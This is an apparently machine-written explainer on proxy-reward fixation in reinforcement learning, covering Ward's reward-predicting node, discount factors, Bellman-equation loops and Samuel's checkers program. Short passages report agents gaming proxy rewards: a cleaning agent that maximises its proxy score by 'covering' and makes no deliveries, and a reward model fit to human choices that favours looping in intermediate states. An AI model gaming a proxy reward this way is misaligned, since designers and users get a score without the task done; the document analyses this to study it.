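# Proxy-reward fixation in reinforcement learning: learned rewards, discounting and extinction

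## What a learned reward is and what it means to get stuck on one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Rewards often come only after many actions, so many agents also learn a signal that predicts reward and train on it in the meantime. Proxy-reward fixation occurs when this learned signal keeps strengthening a behaviour that brings no reward, so the agent repeats the behaviour, sometimes endlessly. Ward (2016) warned of this problem in *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks*, which proposed a small self-training network. His remedy was a discount factor, a multiplier below 1 that shrinks the learned signal with each step away from the real reward.

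### An agent in a corridor

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 1, and at each step it moves left, moves right or stays put. Entering cell 5, the goal, gives the only reward, which is 1, and ends the run. The agent then starts again in cell 1.

At first the agent wanders. Once it has reached the goal a few times, it has learned that cell 4 comes just before a reward. Suppose the designer treats that prediction as a reward, so that any action that lands the agent in a cell that strongly predicts reward becomes more likely. On some later run the agent happens to stay in cell 4 for a step. Staying counts as landing in such a cell, so it becomes more likely, and the agent stays again. Moving right ends the run, so it is strengthened at most once per run, whereas staying returns the agent to the same choice and can be strengthened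 hundreds of times in a row. As a result, the agent stops going to the goal, even though it is only one step away.

In standard terms, the cell the agent occupies is its state, and left, right and stay are its actions. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The 1 at the goal is the true reward, the one the designer wants the agent to obtain. Cell 4 has become a proxy, something the agent has associated with the true reward and now treats as rewarding.

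Agents of this kind aim at more than the next reward. They aim at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A high γ means little discounting. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves right from cell 4 has a return of 1, because the reward comes immediately. From cell 3 the reward comes one step later, so the return is 0.9. It is 0.81 from cell 2 and about 0.73 from cell 1. These expected returns are the cells' values for an agent that always moves right. Value is different from reward, so cell 4 can have a value of 1 even though the agent gets no reward for standing in it.

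The agent has to estimate values from experience. A common method is the one-step temporal-difference update, which the agent applies after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of the two states' values. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate of V(s). The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

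Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent always walks straight to the goal. On the first run, only the last move changes an estimate, raising V(4) to 0.5. On the second run, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 gives no reward, but cell 4's estimate is now 0.5, so V(3) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The next move raises V(4) to 0.75. With each run, the positive estimates spread further back along the corridor.

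Cell 3 gained its 0.225 from another estimate, before any reward had arrived on that run. Updating one prediction towards another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step, but it also lets an estimate rise or stay high without any reward in between. A learned signal can therefore stop tracking the reward it once predicted.

### Why learn a signal at all

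Psychologists observed the same arrangement in animals long before anyone built it into a network. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often an animal makes a response when the event depends on that response. Food is the usual example. An animal presses a lever more often if food follows.

A primary reinforcer needs no learning. A sweet taste, for example, is reinforcing the first time an animal encounters it, according to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. The sight of a food becomes reinforcing only by association, when it regularly comes before the food's flavour. It is then a conditioned reinforcer, which many authors call a secondary reinforcer. Ward prefers "conditioned" because "secondary" suggests a chain of only two steps, and his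 chains can be much longer. Animals can build such chains too. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, a cue paired only with another cue, which was itself paired with food, could still reinforce rats' behaviour.

A conditioned reinforcer is useful when the primary reward can't be delivered at the moment of the behaviour. *Incorporating a Behavioral Medicine Approach in the Multi-Modal Management*, a clinical commentary on horses, describes a trainer who wants to reward a horse at the moment it goes from walk to trot. The trainer can't feed the horse at that instant, but can mark it with a click and give the food just afterwards, provided that the horse has learned what a click means. According to the commentary, the click keeps its power only if food always follows it. This may be too strict as a law of behaviour, since *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* notes that B. F. Skinner's food-paired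 click reinforced lever pressing without any food deliveries. It is still a sensible rule for a trainer, but an artificial agent that generates its own conditioned reinforcers has no trainer to ensure that the primary reward follows them.

Delay causes the same problem for an artificial agent. Ward trained a network to move a target to the centre of a three-by-three grid, one step at a time and never diagonally, with reward only on arrival. When the network could learn only from immediate reward, it succeeded from the four cells next to the centre but failed from the corners, because a corner needs two moves and the first earns no reward. Researchers call the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward temporal credit assignment. When Ward added an output trained to signal that reward was coming, the four adjacent cells became proxies and the network solved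 the corners as well. Because the agent needs these proxies, any cure for fixation that simply removes learned signals would also bring back the credit assignment problem.

### Three uses of a learned signal

"Training on a learned signal" can mean different things, and the risk of getting stuck depends on the meaning. In the corridor example, we can suppose that the agent's number for cell 4 has settled at 1, its correct value.

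The agent may use the number as a prediction, in which case it serves only as a target for other predictions and a guide to choice, as in the temporal-difference update. In cell 4, moving right gives an immediate reward of 1. Staying gives no reward and leaves the agent in a cell with a value of 1, which is discounted to 0.9 because it comes a step later, so the agent moves right. Without discounting, both options would have a value of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer moving.

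The number may instead work as a switch. The learning rule checks whether the signal in the new state exceeds a threshold, and if it does, the rule reinforces the last action. Ward does this, with a threshold of about 0.8. Above the threshold the size of the signal makes no difference to the action: the network strengthens the move in the same way at 0.81 as at 0.99. Staying in cell 4 and moving to the goal both pass the test. What can save the agent is a fall in the signal to below the threshold, and that depends on how the network trains the signal itself. (Ward's network trains it as a discounted prediction, so his scheme combines the switch with the use described in the previous paragraph.)

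Alternatively, the agent collects the number as reward at every step and adds it up. Staying in cell 4 now brings 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10, while moving to the goal brings 1 and ends the run. Staying earns more, so a better learning algorithm would only learn to stay sooner. The error is that the value of cell 4 already represents all the reward to come, so an agent that collects it at every step counts the same goal ten times without reaching it.

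*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to optimise an approximate, or proxy, reward function. One way to get such a function, and the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, is to fit a neural network to people's choices between possible outcomes. But people consider what an outcome will lead to when they choose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a common fitting method can therefore assign high reward to states that are valuable only for what they may lead to. In their three-state example, the policy that earns the most learned reward stays forever in the intermediate state that leads to the goal. That state gives a true reward of −1 per step, and no policy in the example earns less true reward.

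### What counts as fixation

Proxy-reward fixation is the continued repetition of behaviour because a learned reward signal reinforces it, although the behaviour brings no true reward.

An occasional wasted step does not count as "continued repetition". The behaviour usually forms a circuit, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to the same or a similar state. Staying in place is the shortest circuit, and pacing between cells 3 and 4 would be another.

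The word "because" makes this a causal claim, which one can test by switching off the learned signal and continuing training with everything else unchanged. A fixated behaviour then loses the reward that sustained it. Ward uses "stuck" for two situations that this test separates. His agent got stuck in the corners of the grid before it had any learned signal, because it had not found out what to do there. Later he warns of an agent "becoming infinitely rewarded on a proxy reward", and only this is fixation. He bases the warning on reasoning and reports no run in which he left out the discount and saw the agent get stuck.

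"No true reward" is the easiest part to misjudge from outside, because the signal may have been accurate when the agent learned it. Cell 4 does come just before the goal for an agent that moves on. The prediction becomes false only when the agent stops moving on, and by then the signal is reinforcing that change.

Several other failures look much the same to someone watching the agent and have different causes.

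The closest case that the definition excludes is what Ward calls the "suboptimal policy (path) limitation", in which the agent has learned a sequence of actions that reliably reaches the goal but is not the most efficient. In his grid, an agent might take the target from a corner to the centre in four moves when two would do. Learned signals along the way support the detour, so the case meets the causal part of the definition, but the true reward arrives on every run, which excludes it. The remedy also differs. Ward suggests lowering the reward or raising the threshold until the long route no longer qualifies, though this leads to renewed and possibly risky exploration.

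Too little exploration can also leave an agent repeating itself. Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 on every press, and the right one gives 10 on one press in five, an average of 2. The agent tries the right lever once, gets nothing and never presses it again. It gets half the reward it could, but true reward keeps it at the left lever. An occasional random press of the right lever would eventually correct its estimate of that lever's value. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent has already found the goal. A random step may carry it over the line now and then, but on the next run it can stop in cell 4 again as long as the signal still favours staying. The two problems overlap in Ward's design, where the network tries new actions only when its reward signal falls below the threshold. A fixated agent of that kind would stop exploring because of the fixation.

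A reward function can also be wrong because people designed it badly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trains a cleaning agent for 500 episodes on a hand-designed proxy reward alone. The finished policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It used an action called "cover" twice and made no deliveries. A second agent, trained under an added constraint, also scored 23 on the proxy, but it never used "cover" and earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. The proxy score therefore could not distinguish the agent that did some of the job from the one that did none of it. No part of the reward was learned from data. The first agent correctly learned what the designers' formula rewarded, but the formula rewarded the wrong thing.

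If the designer of the corridor had written "+1 for each step in cell 4" into the program, the agent would stand in cell 4 just as it does when fixated, and an observer could not tell the two cases apart from its movements. They differ in where the signal came from and what could change it. A signal that the agent keeps updating may fall as the agent stays and no reward arrives, while a written formula gives the same value on every step. A reward function that designers fit to human choices and then freeze shares a feature with each. It was learned from data, so an agent that circles to collect it fully meets the definition of fixation, but further experience will not lower the value it gives.

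## How a reward-predicting node works and why it is discounted

Ward's network keeps training its learned signal for as long as it runs, so a signal that has become false can fall again. Whether it does depends on one multiplication in the training rule. Ward built the scheme in two stages, starting with a rule that can learn single moves and then adding an output that lets the network learn sequences but also introduces the risk of fixation.

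### Learning single moves

The network for the grid task has nine inputs, one for each cell, and twelve hidden nodes. Its four outputs, which Ward calls motor nodes, stand for up, down, left and right. Every node has an activation between 0 and 1, and a motor node is on when its activation exceeds 0.5. The target moves only when exactly one motor node is on, so only four of the 16 possible on-off patterns move it. The other twelve leave it where it is, for instance when all four motor nodes are off or when "left" and "right" are both on.

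In ordinary supervised training, a designer supplies the correct output for every input, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the network's connection weights to reduce the error. Ward keeps backpropagation but has no correct outputs to give it. His rule waits to see what the output leads to and only then sets a desired activation for each motor node:

if reward follows: 1 for a node that was on, 0 for a node that was off

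if no reward follows: a random number between 0.45 and 0.55

This is his equation 1. Reward strengthens the network's tendency to repeat the output it has just produced. Without reward, every motor node drifts back towards the borderline of 0.5, where a small change can switch it on or off, so the network starts to produce different outputs.

Ackley and Littman describe an earlier rule of the same kind in *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning*. Their network also trains towards the output it just produced after a success, but after a failure it trains towards the opposite output, with "on" and "off" swapped. They point out that any choice of direction after a failure involves an assumption about the problem. Their choice would suit Ward's grid badly, because the opposite of one active motor node is three active ones, which leave the target still. Ward assumes less by using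 random values. In a later version of his scheme, he found that random values from the whole range between 0 and 1 worked at least as well.

Learning without correct answers takes longer, as Ward showed with a small logic task called XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Starting from the same weights, the network needed 2,182 pattern presentations when he supplied the answers and 7,550 when it had to find them by trial and error. (A presentation is one showing of an input to the network.)

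In the grid, the rule learned the correct move from the four cells next to the centre after 116,816 presentations. The rule never learned the correct moves from the corners, where the agent spent much of its time, because equation 1 randomises any move that brings no reward.

### Adding a node that predicts reward

The reward-predicting node that Ward added for the corners is a fifth output, which drives no motor. The network trains it on its own activation one step later, according to equation 2:

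desired activation = γ × next activation, if the next activation exceeds the threshold

desired activation = 0, otherwise

Ward's example uses a γ of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8. Arrival at the goal counts as a signal of 1, so the node's desired activation for the step before the goal is 0.95.

The node also affects the motor nodes. In the new version, "reward follows" in equation 1 is true if the target reaches the centre or if the reward node's next activation exceeds the threshold.

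Suppose the target is in the top middle cell and, by chance, only "down" is on. The target moves to the centre and the true reward arrives. The rule strengthens "down" for the top middle cell and trains the reward node there towards 0.95. After enough repetitions, the node's activation in that cell passes the threshold of 0.8. On a later run, the target starts in the top left corner and a random output moves it right, into the top middle cell. No true reward arrives, but the reward node is above the threshold, so the rule strengthens "right" in the corner just as it would if the target had reached the centre. It also trains the reward node in the corner towards 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025.

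With the extra node, the network solved the whole grid, including the corners, in 110,324 presentations, about 6% fewer than it had needed for the easier half of the task. Ward gives only one figure for each version, so the difference may be due to chance, but the added node did not make learning much slower.

Ward then set a longer problem in the same grid. The target starts in the middle of the left-hand column and has to reach the top middle cell. An invisible barrier blocks the two-move routes, leaving a four-move route through the centre, the middle of the right-hand column and the top right corner. The network learned this route in 80,184 presentations and formed proxies in the three intermediate cells, starting with the one nearest the goal. When Ward replaced backpropagation with a simpler rule that adjusts each connection using only the nodes at its two ends and the reward signal,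 the network learned the same maze in 18,212 presentations. This version also kept the 95% discount on the reward node.

### How far back the chain reaches

Each proxy gets its strength from the next one along, so the discount applies again at every step away from the goal. When learning is complete, the reward node's activations should be about:

0.95, 0.9025, 0.857, 0.815, 0.774

The first number belongs to the cell one step from the goal, and the last, which is below 0.8, belongs to the cell five steps away. An agent in that fifth cell can still learn the right move, because the move takes it to a cell with a signal of 0.815. But the fifth cell can't serve as a proxy. When an agent six steps away moves into it, the signal is 0.774, so the move counts as a failure and the rule randomises it. At these settings, the network can form four proxies and learn a route of five moves.

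Ward writes that chains of behaviours can be "arbitrarily deep", depending on the strength of the reward and the discount. A stronger reward can't lengthen the chain much, because no activation can exceed 1. A longer chain therefore needs a higher γ or a lower threshold. Neither of his tasks reaches this limit, since the grid needs only one proxy and the maze needs a chain of three.

His description leaves some doubt about which threshold applies. He gives every output node a threshold of 0.5 and then, in the next steps of the procedure, sets a reward threshold of "eg > 0.8". Equation 2 uses the symbol for a node's own threshold, which would make it 0.5, but he calls it the reward threshold when he introduces the equation. A later equation uses a separate symbol for the reward threshold, so he more likely means 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the chain would have 13 proxies instead of four.

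The threshold also affects what the network learns inside the grid. Once the network has solved the tracking task, the reward node outputs about 0.95 in the cells beside the centre and 0.9025 in the corners. All eight values exceed a threshold of 0.8, so the rule would strengthen any move between these cells, including one that takes the target away from the centre and into a corner. The trained agent still does well because its outputs have become decisive and it no longer tries such moves. A threshold of 0.92 would stop rewarding moves into corners and keep the four useful proxies. In the maze, however, the same threshold would leave only one proxy, and the agent would never learn to leave its starting cell in the right direction. Ward's remedy for an inefficient route is to raise the threshold, but this also shortens the chain of proxies.

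He mentions the alternative of using a separate reward node for each number of steps from the goal, which would avoid fading activations. One node would mean "one step away", another "two steps away", and so on. The length of the chain would then depend on how many of these nodes the designer provides.

### What happens when the target stays still

The calculations below apply Ward's equations to the simplest circuit, in which the target doesn't move. They are not Ward's own, because he doesn't work through a case of the fixation that the discount is meant to prevent.

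In the top middle cell example, the reward node's activation is 0.95. If the network produces one of the twelve patterns that leave the target still, the next input is the same, so the reward node's next activation is also 0.95. Because this exceeds 0.8, the rule strengthens that output even though it did not move the target.

Without a discount, γ is 1, so the node's desired activation is 1 × 0.95, the same as its current activation. The error is zero, so the node doesn't change. On the next step everything is the same except that the motor nodes are slightly more decisive, and this can continue indefinitely. Because no failure triggers exploration, the network makes no random moves that could carry the target out of the cell.

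With γ at 0.95, the desired activation is 0.95 × 0.95. If the network corrects the whole error in each update, the node falls as follows:

0.95 → 0.9025 → 0.857 → 0.815 → 0.774

The rule strengthens staying four times. The fifth time, the signal is below the threshold, so the rule randomises the motor nodes and trains the reward node towards 0, and the agent begins to explore again. The values are the same as those of successive cells in the chain leading back from the goal. In the loop, a single cell takes these values in turn, because each time the agent stays still, it treats the cell as one step further from the goal.

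For the same reason, a discount that allows long chains also takes longer to end loops. The table gives the number of proxies that fit in a chain. With full updates, this is also how many times the rule strengthens staying in the cell next to the goal before the signal fails the test.

| γ | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 692 |
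| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At a threshold of 0.8, a γ of 0.9 would end the loop after two repetitions, but the network then couldn't learn Ward's maze, which needs three proxies. A γ of 0.999 would let the network learn a route of more than 200 moves, but would also reward more than 200 repetitions of doing nothing.

A real network learns more gradually. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the fall from 0.95 to below 0.8 takes 35 updates instead of four. Ward's learning formula makes even smaller changes when a node is near the top of its range, because it multiplies the error by a(1 − a), where a is the node's activation. At 0.95 this factor is less than 0.05. With his learning rate of 1 and the hidden nodes at about 0.5, the fall would take roughly 100 updates, ignoring changes to the weights between the inputs and the hidden nodes. A hundred updates are few for a task that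 takes 110,000 presentations, but the network strengthens the useless output during each of those updates and then has to unlearn it.

Longer circuits fade in the same way. Suppose the signal in the top middle cell has fallen below 0.8 and the agent is trying new outputs there. One of them moves the target into the corner, where the signal is still 0.9025. The rule strengthens this move even though it leads away from the goal, and the corner's learned output brings the target straight back. With full updates, the signal in the top middle cell rises to 0.857, the corner's drops to 0.815, and the top middle cell's then drops to 0.774. The next move into the top middle cell fails the test, so the detour breaks down after three rewarded moves.

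A trained agent does not normally get stuck in a loop, because the events that raise the reward node in a cell also teach the network the correct move there. One possible cause of a loop is interference, since the same twelve hidden nodes serve every cell and learning about one can disturb the output in another. A change in the world is a clearer cause. Ward says that Rags, a small wheeled robot he built that learned to turn towards a red frisbee, would adapt if someone reversed its wheel motors. But Rags used the simpler scheme without a reward node, in which a move goes unrewarded as soon as it stops working. If the controls in the grid were reversed, "down" in the top middle cell would push the target up against the edge. Assuming that the edge stops it, the target would stay in a cell with a high signal, so a network with a reward node would at first strengthen the move that had stopped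 working. It would adapt after a delay with a discount, but might not adapt at all without one.

Two of Ward's suggested variations would make such loops more likely. In one, the network has no reward node and instead tests whether its motor outputs are decisive. Ward's reason is that only behaviour the network has already reinforced becomes decisive. But equation 1 trains those outputs towards 1 or 0 with no discount. If nothing else changed, a decisive output that did not move the target would count as its own reward, and each repetition would make it more decisive. Ward adds that the strength of what the network learns would be proportional to the reward, so he may intend some reduction with distance, but he gives no equation for it.

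His other suggestion is a "laziness principle", which reduces the reward in proportion to the activity of the outputs so that the network drops useless ones. In a proxy cell, this would favour doing nothing, because the least active pattern has every motor node off and leaves the target where it is.

### The evidence for the scheme

Ward's experiments reasonably support his argument that the discount was mild enough for the network to learn routes of two and four moves. But without a run at γ = 1, they can't show whether the discount was necessary. Ward also states that behaviour weakens and becomes random when the designer removes the reward, but he provides no extinction curve or step count.

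The work is a preprint by a single author, and it tests the reward node on a grid of nine cells. It gives each result as one number, with no indication of how much it varies between runs. Ackley and Littman report medians of five runs and compare their network with a lookup table. The table stores one output for each input and tries the next possible output after every failure. On the task of reporting whether most inputs were on, the table was faster for small problems, but the network was faster from about six inputs.

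A lookup table would also be a useful comparison for Ward's grid. In each cell beside the centre, it would find the correct move within 16 visits, because there are only 16 patterns to try. Ward's network took 116,816 presentations to learn those four moves, although it spent much of that time in the corners. A network can still be worth using in larger problems, where it can apply what it learns about one input to others, but it has little chance to do this in a grid with nine separate inputs. Ward expects learning to slow as the number of output nodes grows, since the agent has more combinations to search.

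He also acknowledges a timing problem. The same network chooses actions and predicts reward, so it produces its next action before it has learned from the latest prediction. He proposes an actor–critic design, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict reward and trains the actor.

Andrew Barto and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts had built such a design by the early 1980s. Its critic passes on the change in predicted reward from one step to the next, with the newer prediction discounted, whereas Ward's node passes on the prediction itself. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, wrote their own version of Barto's controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, and found an error in the university's program. Once they had corrected it, the controller could no longer learn, because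 the pole reached its limit within a single time step. They replaced the 0.25-metre pole with a 10-metre one, and the controller then learned the task. In a typical run, it passed 10,000 steps without a failure on its 28th attempt.

Politis and Licata also varied the discount factor, which Ward doesn't report doing. They tried a wide range of values for γ and three other settings, with two step lengths. Barto's choices worked best when the controller acted every 0.025 seconds, but when it acted every 0.1 seconds, the best γ was 0.85. A discount applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.85 every 0.1 seconds discounts the future at the same rate as about 0.96 every 0.025 seconds. Ward's 95% is an example, not a recommended constant, and a designer who changed the size of the agent's steps would have to choose it again.

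No one appears to have published a replication of Ward's experiments or a later study that tests his claim about the discount. A test would be simple, and he released his C program on GitHub. One could train the network until it solves the grid, reverse the controls and compare how long the target stays in the same cell with γ at 0.95, 0.99 and 1. If Ward is right, the delay should grow with γ and have no definite end when γ is 1. The maze could test whether γ can also be too low. With a threshold of 0.8, the maze's third proxy exists only if γ³ is greater than 0.8, so the network should fail to learn the full route when γ is below about 0.93.

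The outcome at γ = 1 is less certain than the calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the reward node's prediction as a separate number for each cell. In Ward's network, the reward node and the motor nodes share a hidden layer. Each time the network strengthens the useless output, it also changes that layer slightly, and the reward node's prediction may drift up or down. Downward drift could eventually free an agent that has no discount, and upward drift could keep a discounted agent stuck for longer.

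## Why a learned value can sustain itself without any reward

In Ward's grid, a target that stays still creates a loop that keeps the reward node's signal high. Any agent that updates one prediction towards another can enter a similar loop, in which each estimate supports the next and no reward ever arrives. Whether the estimates can stay high depends on the equation that value learning is designed to satisfy.

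### The loop equation

That equation is the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent with a fixed policy, it requires the value of each state to equal the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

The temporal-difference update moves each estimate towards the right-hand side. Once the two sides agree, the estimates stop changing on average.

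Suppose the agent in the corridor always stays in cell 4. Its reward is 0 and its next state is cell 4 again, so the equation becomes:

V = γV

When γ is 0.9, only V = 0 satisfies the equation V = γV, but when γ is 1, every number does. So with γ at 1, the update has no error to correct even if the estimate is 1, 50 or −3, although staying forever earns a return of 0.

In a circuit of n states without reward, each state's value is γ times the value of the next. Following this all the way round gives:

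V = γⁿV

If γ is 1, the n states must share one value, which can be any number, but if γ is below 1, every value must be 0. For example, in a circuit of ten states with γ at 0.99, γⁿ is about 0.904, so each value must equal 90.4% of itself, which is true only of 0. With γ below 1, the values must also be 0 when the next state in the circuit is chosen at random. The highest value must then equal γ times an average of values that are no higher, which is impossible if it is positive. The same reasoning, applied to the lowest value, rules out negative numbers.

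Discounting also gives a single solution for a whole task, including its rewards. Suppose two lists of estimates for the same states have a largest disagreement of 10. When we apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to both lists, the rewards are the same and cancel out in the comparison, leaving only the disagreement about the next state, multiplied by γ. With γ at 0.9, the largest disagreement falls to at most 9, then 8.1, and so on towards 0. Two different solutions can't exist, because applying the equation leaves each solution unchanged but would have to shrink the gap between them. Mathematicians call an operation that always brings lists closer together in this way a contraction. With γ at 1, the gap may stay at 10.

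The discount doesn't have to be a fixed percentage. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for other functions of the next value, provided that the function's slope stays between 0 and some limit. The paper allows a limit of 1, but guaranteeing a single solution requires a limit below 1, because a limit of 1 would include the case with no discounting. One of the paper's functions replaces a positive value v with (v + 1)^γ − 1, which shrinks large values by a greater proportion than small ones. With γ at 0.99, it reduces a value of 100 to about 95.4 in one step, whereas ordinary discounting reduces it to 99.

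Some published methods have allowed false values of this kind. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, examined agents whose designers specify tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "keep returning to the charging point". A common approach rewards the agent in states that count towards the task, and uses one discount factor in those states and another everywhere else. Several papers allowed the second factor to be 1, which is appealing because a state's value is then the probability of fulfilling the instruction.

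In an example from Xuan and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives reward forever and has a value of 1. The other leads to a state that returns to itself forever and gives no reward. Without a discount, the second state's value can be any constant, and if it is 2, the agent chooses the loop. Xuan and colleagues prove that the equation identifies the correct values only if the second factor is below 1 or the value of every state in such an inescapable, rewardless loop is fixed at 0.

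Larger undiscounted problems can also have many solutions. According to *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017), fully describing these solutions is an open research question even for linear-quadratic problems, a standard class in control engineering.

A false value can satisfy the equation, but something else has to create it. If an agent keeps its estimates in a table, starts them all at 0 and never finds reward near a loop, the loop's value stays at 0 even without a discount. A false value may arise because the designer set high starting estimates to encourage exploration, or because the world changed after the agent learned. A neural network may also give a useless state a high value because that state resembles a rewarded one. In the corridor, the false value comes from the change in the agent's own behaviour.

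### How fast a false value fades

With γ below 1, a false value in a loop must eventually fall to 0, but it can take a long time. Each time the agent stays in the same state without reward, the temporal-difference update gives:

V ← V + α(γV − V) = [1 − α(1 − γ)] V

So each visit multiplies the false value by 1 − α(1 − γ). With a learning rate α of 0.1, the results are:

| γ | Multiplier per visit | Visits to halve | Visits to fall to 1% |
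| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | 138 | 919 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 1 | never | never |

When γ is close to 1, the half-life of a false value is roughly 0.69 divided by α(1 − γ) visits, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times as long. A higher learning rate α shortens it, but even with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, a false value takes 69 visits to halve. A learning rate that high also makes the estimates fluctuate when rewards vary by chance.

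How long 693 visits take depends on the task. A simulated agent may complete them in less than a second. A robot that acts once a second would need about 12 minutes, and a system that makes one decision a day would need almost two years.

False values take longer to correct in longer circuits, because the agent updates each state only once per lap. In a circuit of ten states with equal false values, halving them at a γ of 0.99 takes roughly 693 laps, or about 6,900 steps. The values fall slowly because a one-step update compares each state only with the next one, whose estimate is almost as high. Each update applies the discount once, whereas the equation V = γⁿV applies it ten times. If the agent instead updated each state towards its discounted estimate for ten steps later, the values would halve in about 72 laps.

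The agent can stop repeating the behaviour before its value reaches 0 if it has a higher estimate for another action. Suppose the false value starts at 1 and another action pays 0.1 at once and ends the run. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate would repeat the behaviour about 220 times at a γ of 0.9 and about 2,300 times at 0.99. A weak discount therefore prevents endless repetition but can still allow thousands of repeats.

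### When the agent knows what the goal is worth

If the agent accurately estimates the value of moving to the goal, it can leave without waiting for any value to fade. In cell 4 of the corridor, moving to the goal and staying have equal value when γ is 1, and moving is worth 1 − γ more when γ is lower. An agent that breaks the tie with a coin toss stays for one extra step on average before it moves. If it breaks the tie by always taking the first action on its list, and "stay" comes first, it never leaves.

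Even with a discount, the advantage of going may be small. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.01, so an agent that overestimates the value of cell 4 by 2% will still prefer to stay.

The outcome also depends on which signal trains the agent's actions. An actor–critic design like Barto's uses the temporal-difference error. If an agent stays in a cell with a value of 0.95 and γ is 0.95, the error is 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.05, so the agent becomes less likely to stay from the first repetition. Ward's rule, by contrast, strengthens staying until the signal falls below the threshold. Without a discount, the temporal-difference error for staying is 0, which neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, so an agent that already has it can keep it.

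### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program for the IBM 704, which he described in 1959, was one of the first learning programs. It had to deal with both the tie and the problem of estimates that merely agree with one another. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton called it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method.

In the first of Samuel's two learning methods, the program stored board positions with their scores and used these to calculate new scores. This caused trouble in endings with two kings against one, which the stronger side can almost always win. Once the program had stored all of these positions as wins, every available move led to a winning position, including moves that only wasted time. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly each time the program passed it back by one move. A quick win then scored higher than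 a slow one, and a losing program would choose the slowest loss. Samuel wrote that several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they did not properly allow for this "sense of direction".

In the second method, the program scored a position by adding up 16 weighted features, which it chose from a list of 38, and a separate term for piece advantage. After each move, it compared its score for the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the new one. It then changed the weights to bring the two closer. This works well if the later score is more accurate. But the program could have made its scores agree by giving every position the same score, because the rule included no separate reward for winning.

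Samuel acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that the program might keep only features that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. To prevent this, he relied on the piece-advantage term, whose weight the program could not change. The term makes a constant score less likely but can't rule it out. If some adjustable features rise and fall with piece advantage, the program could give them weights that cancel the fixed term.

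Game results provided a cruder check. Samuel's learning player, Alpha, played against Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. After Alpha lost or fell behind in a set number of games, usually three, the program reset Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel explained that Alpha could get trapped at a set of weights that was better than any similar set but not the best overall. The reset would also have helped if Alpha's scores had become consistent with one another but no longer reflected who was winning.

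Samuel's results can't show which explanation is right. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. He blamed this instability on other causes, including bad play by the opponent and new features that entered the formula too often. After he changed the program to address them, Alpha won 18 of the next series' first 28 games, lost four and drew six, though he cautioned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Good results against Beta also didn't mean that the program had mastered every kind of position. After 28 games, the second method still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner.

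### Alternatives to discounting

A designer can rule out false values without a discount, but each alternative works only if the task meets certain conditions. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) gives conditions, from earlier work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, under which the undiscounted equation has only one solution. The goal must end the task and have a fixed value of 0, with any reward for success given on the transition into the goal. At least one policy must be certain to reach the goal eventually from every state. Every policy that might never reach the goal must have an expected return of minus infinity from some state. The corridor fails this last condition because staying in cell 4 forever has a return of 0.

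A small penalty for each step would fix this. If every step in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.01, the equation for staying becomes V = V − 0.01, which has no solution. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit lowers the false value by 0.001. Discounting with a γ of 0.99 lowers a value of 1 by the same amount at first, but by less as the value shrinks. The penalty always subtracts the same amount, so a false value of 1 reaches 0 after 1,000 visits and then becomes negative. The designer has to choose the penalty carefully, because at 0.01 per step a goal worth 1 is not worth a journey of more than 100 steps, and an agent that can end the run early would do better to quit.

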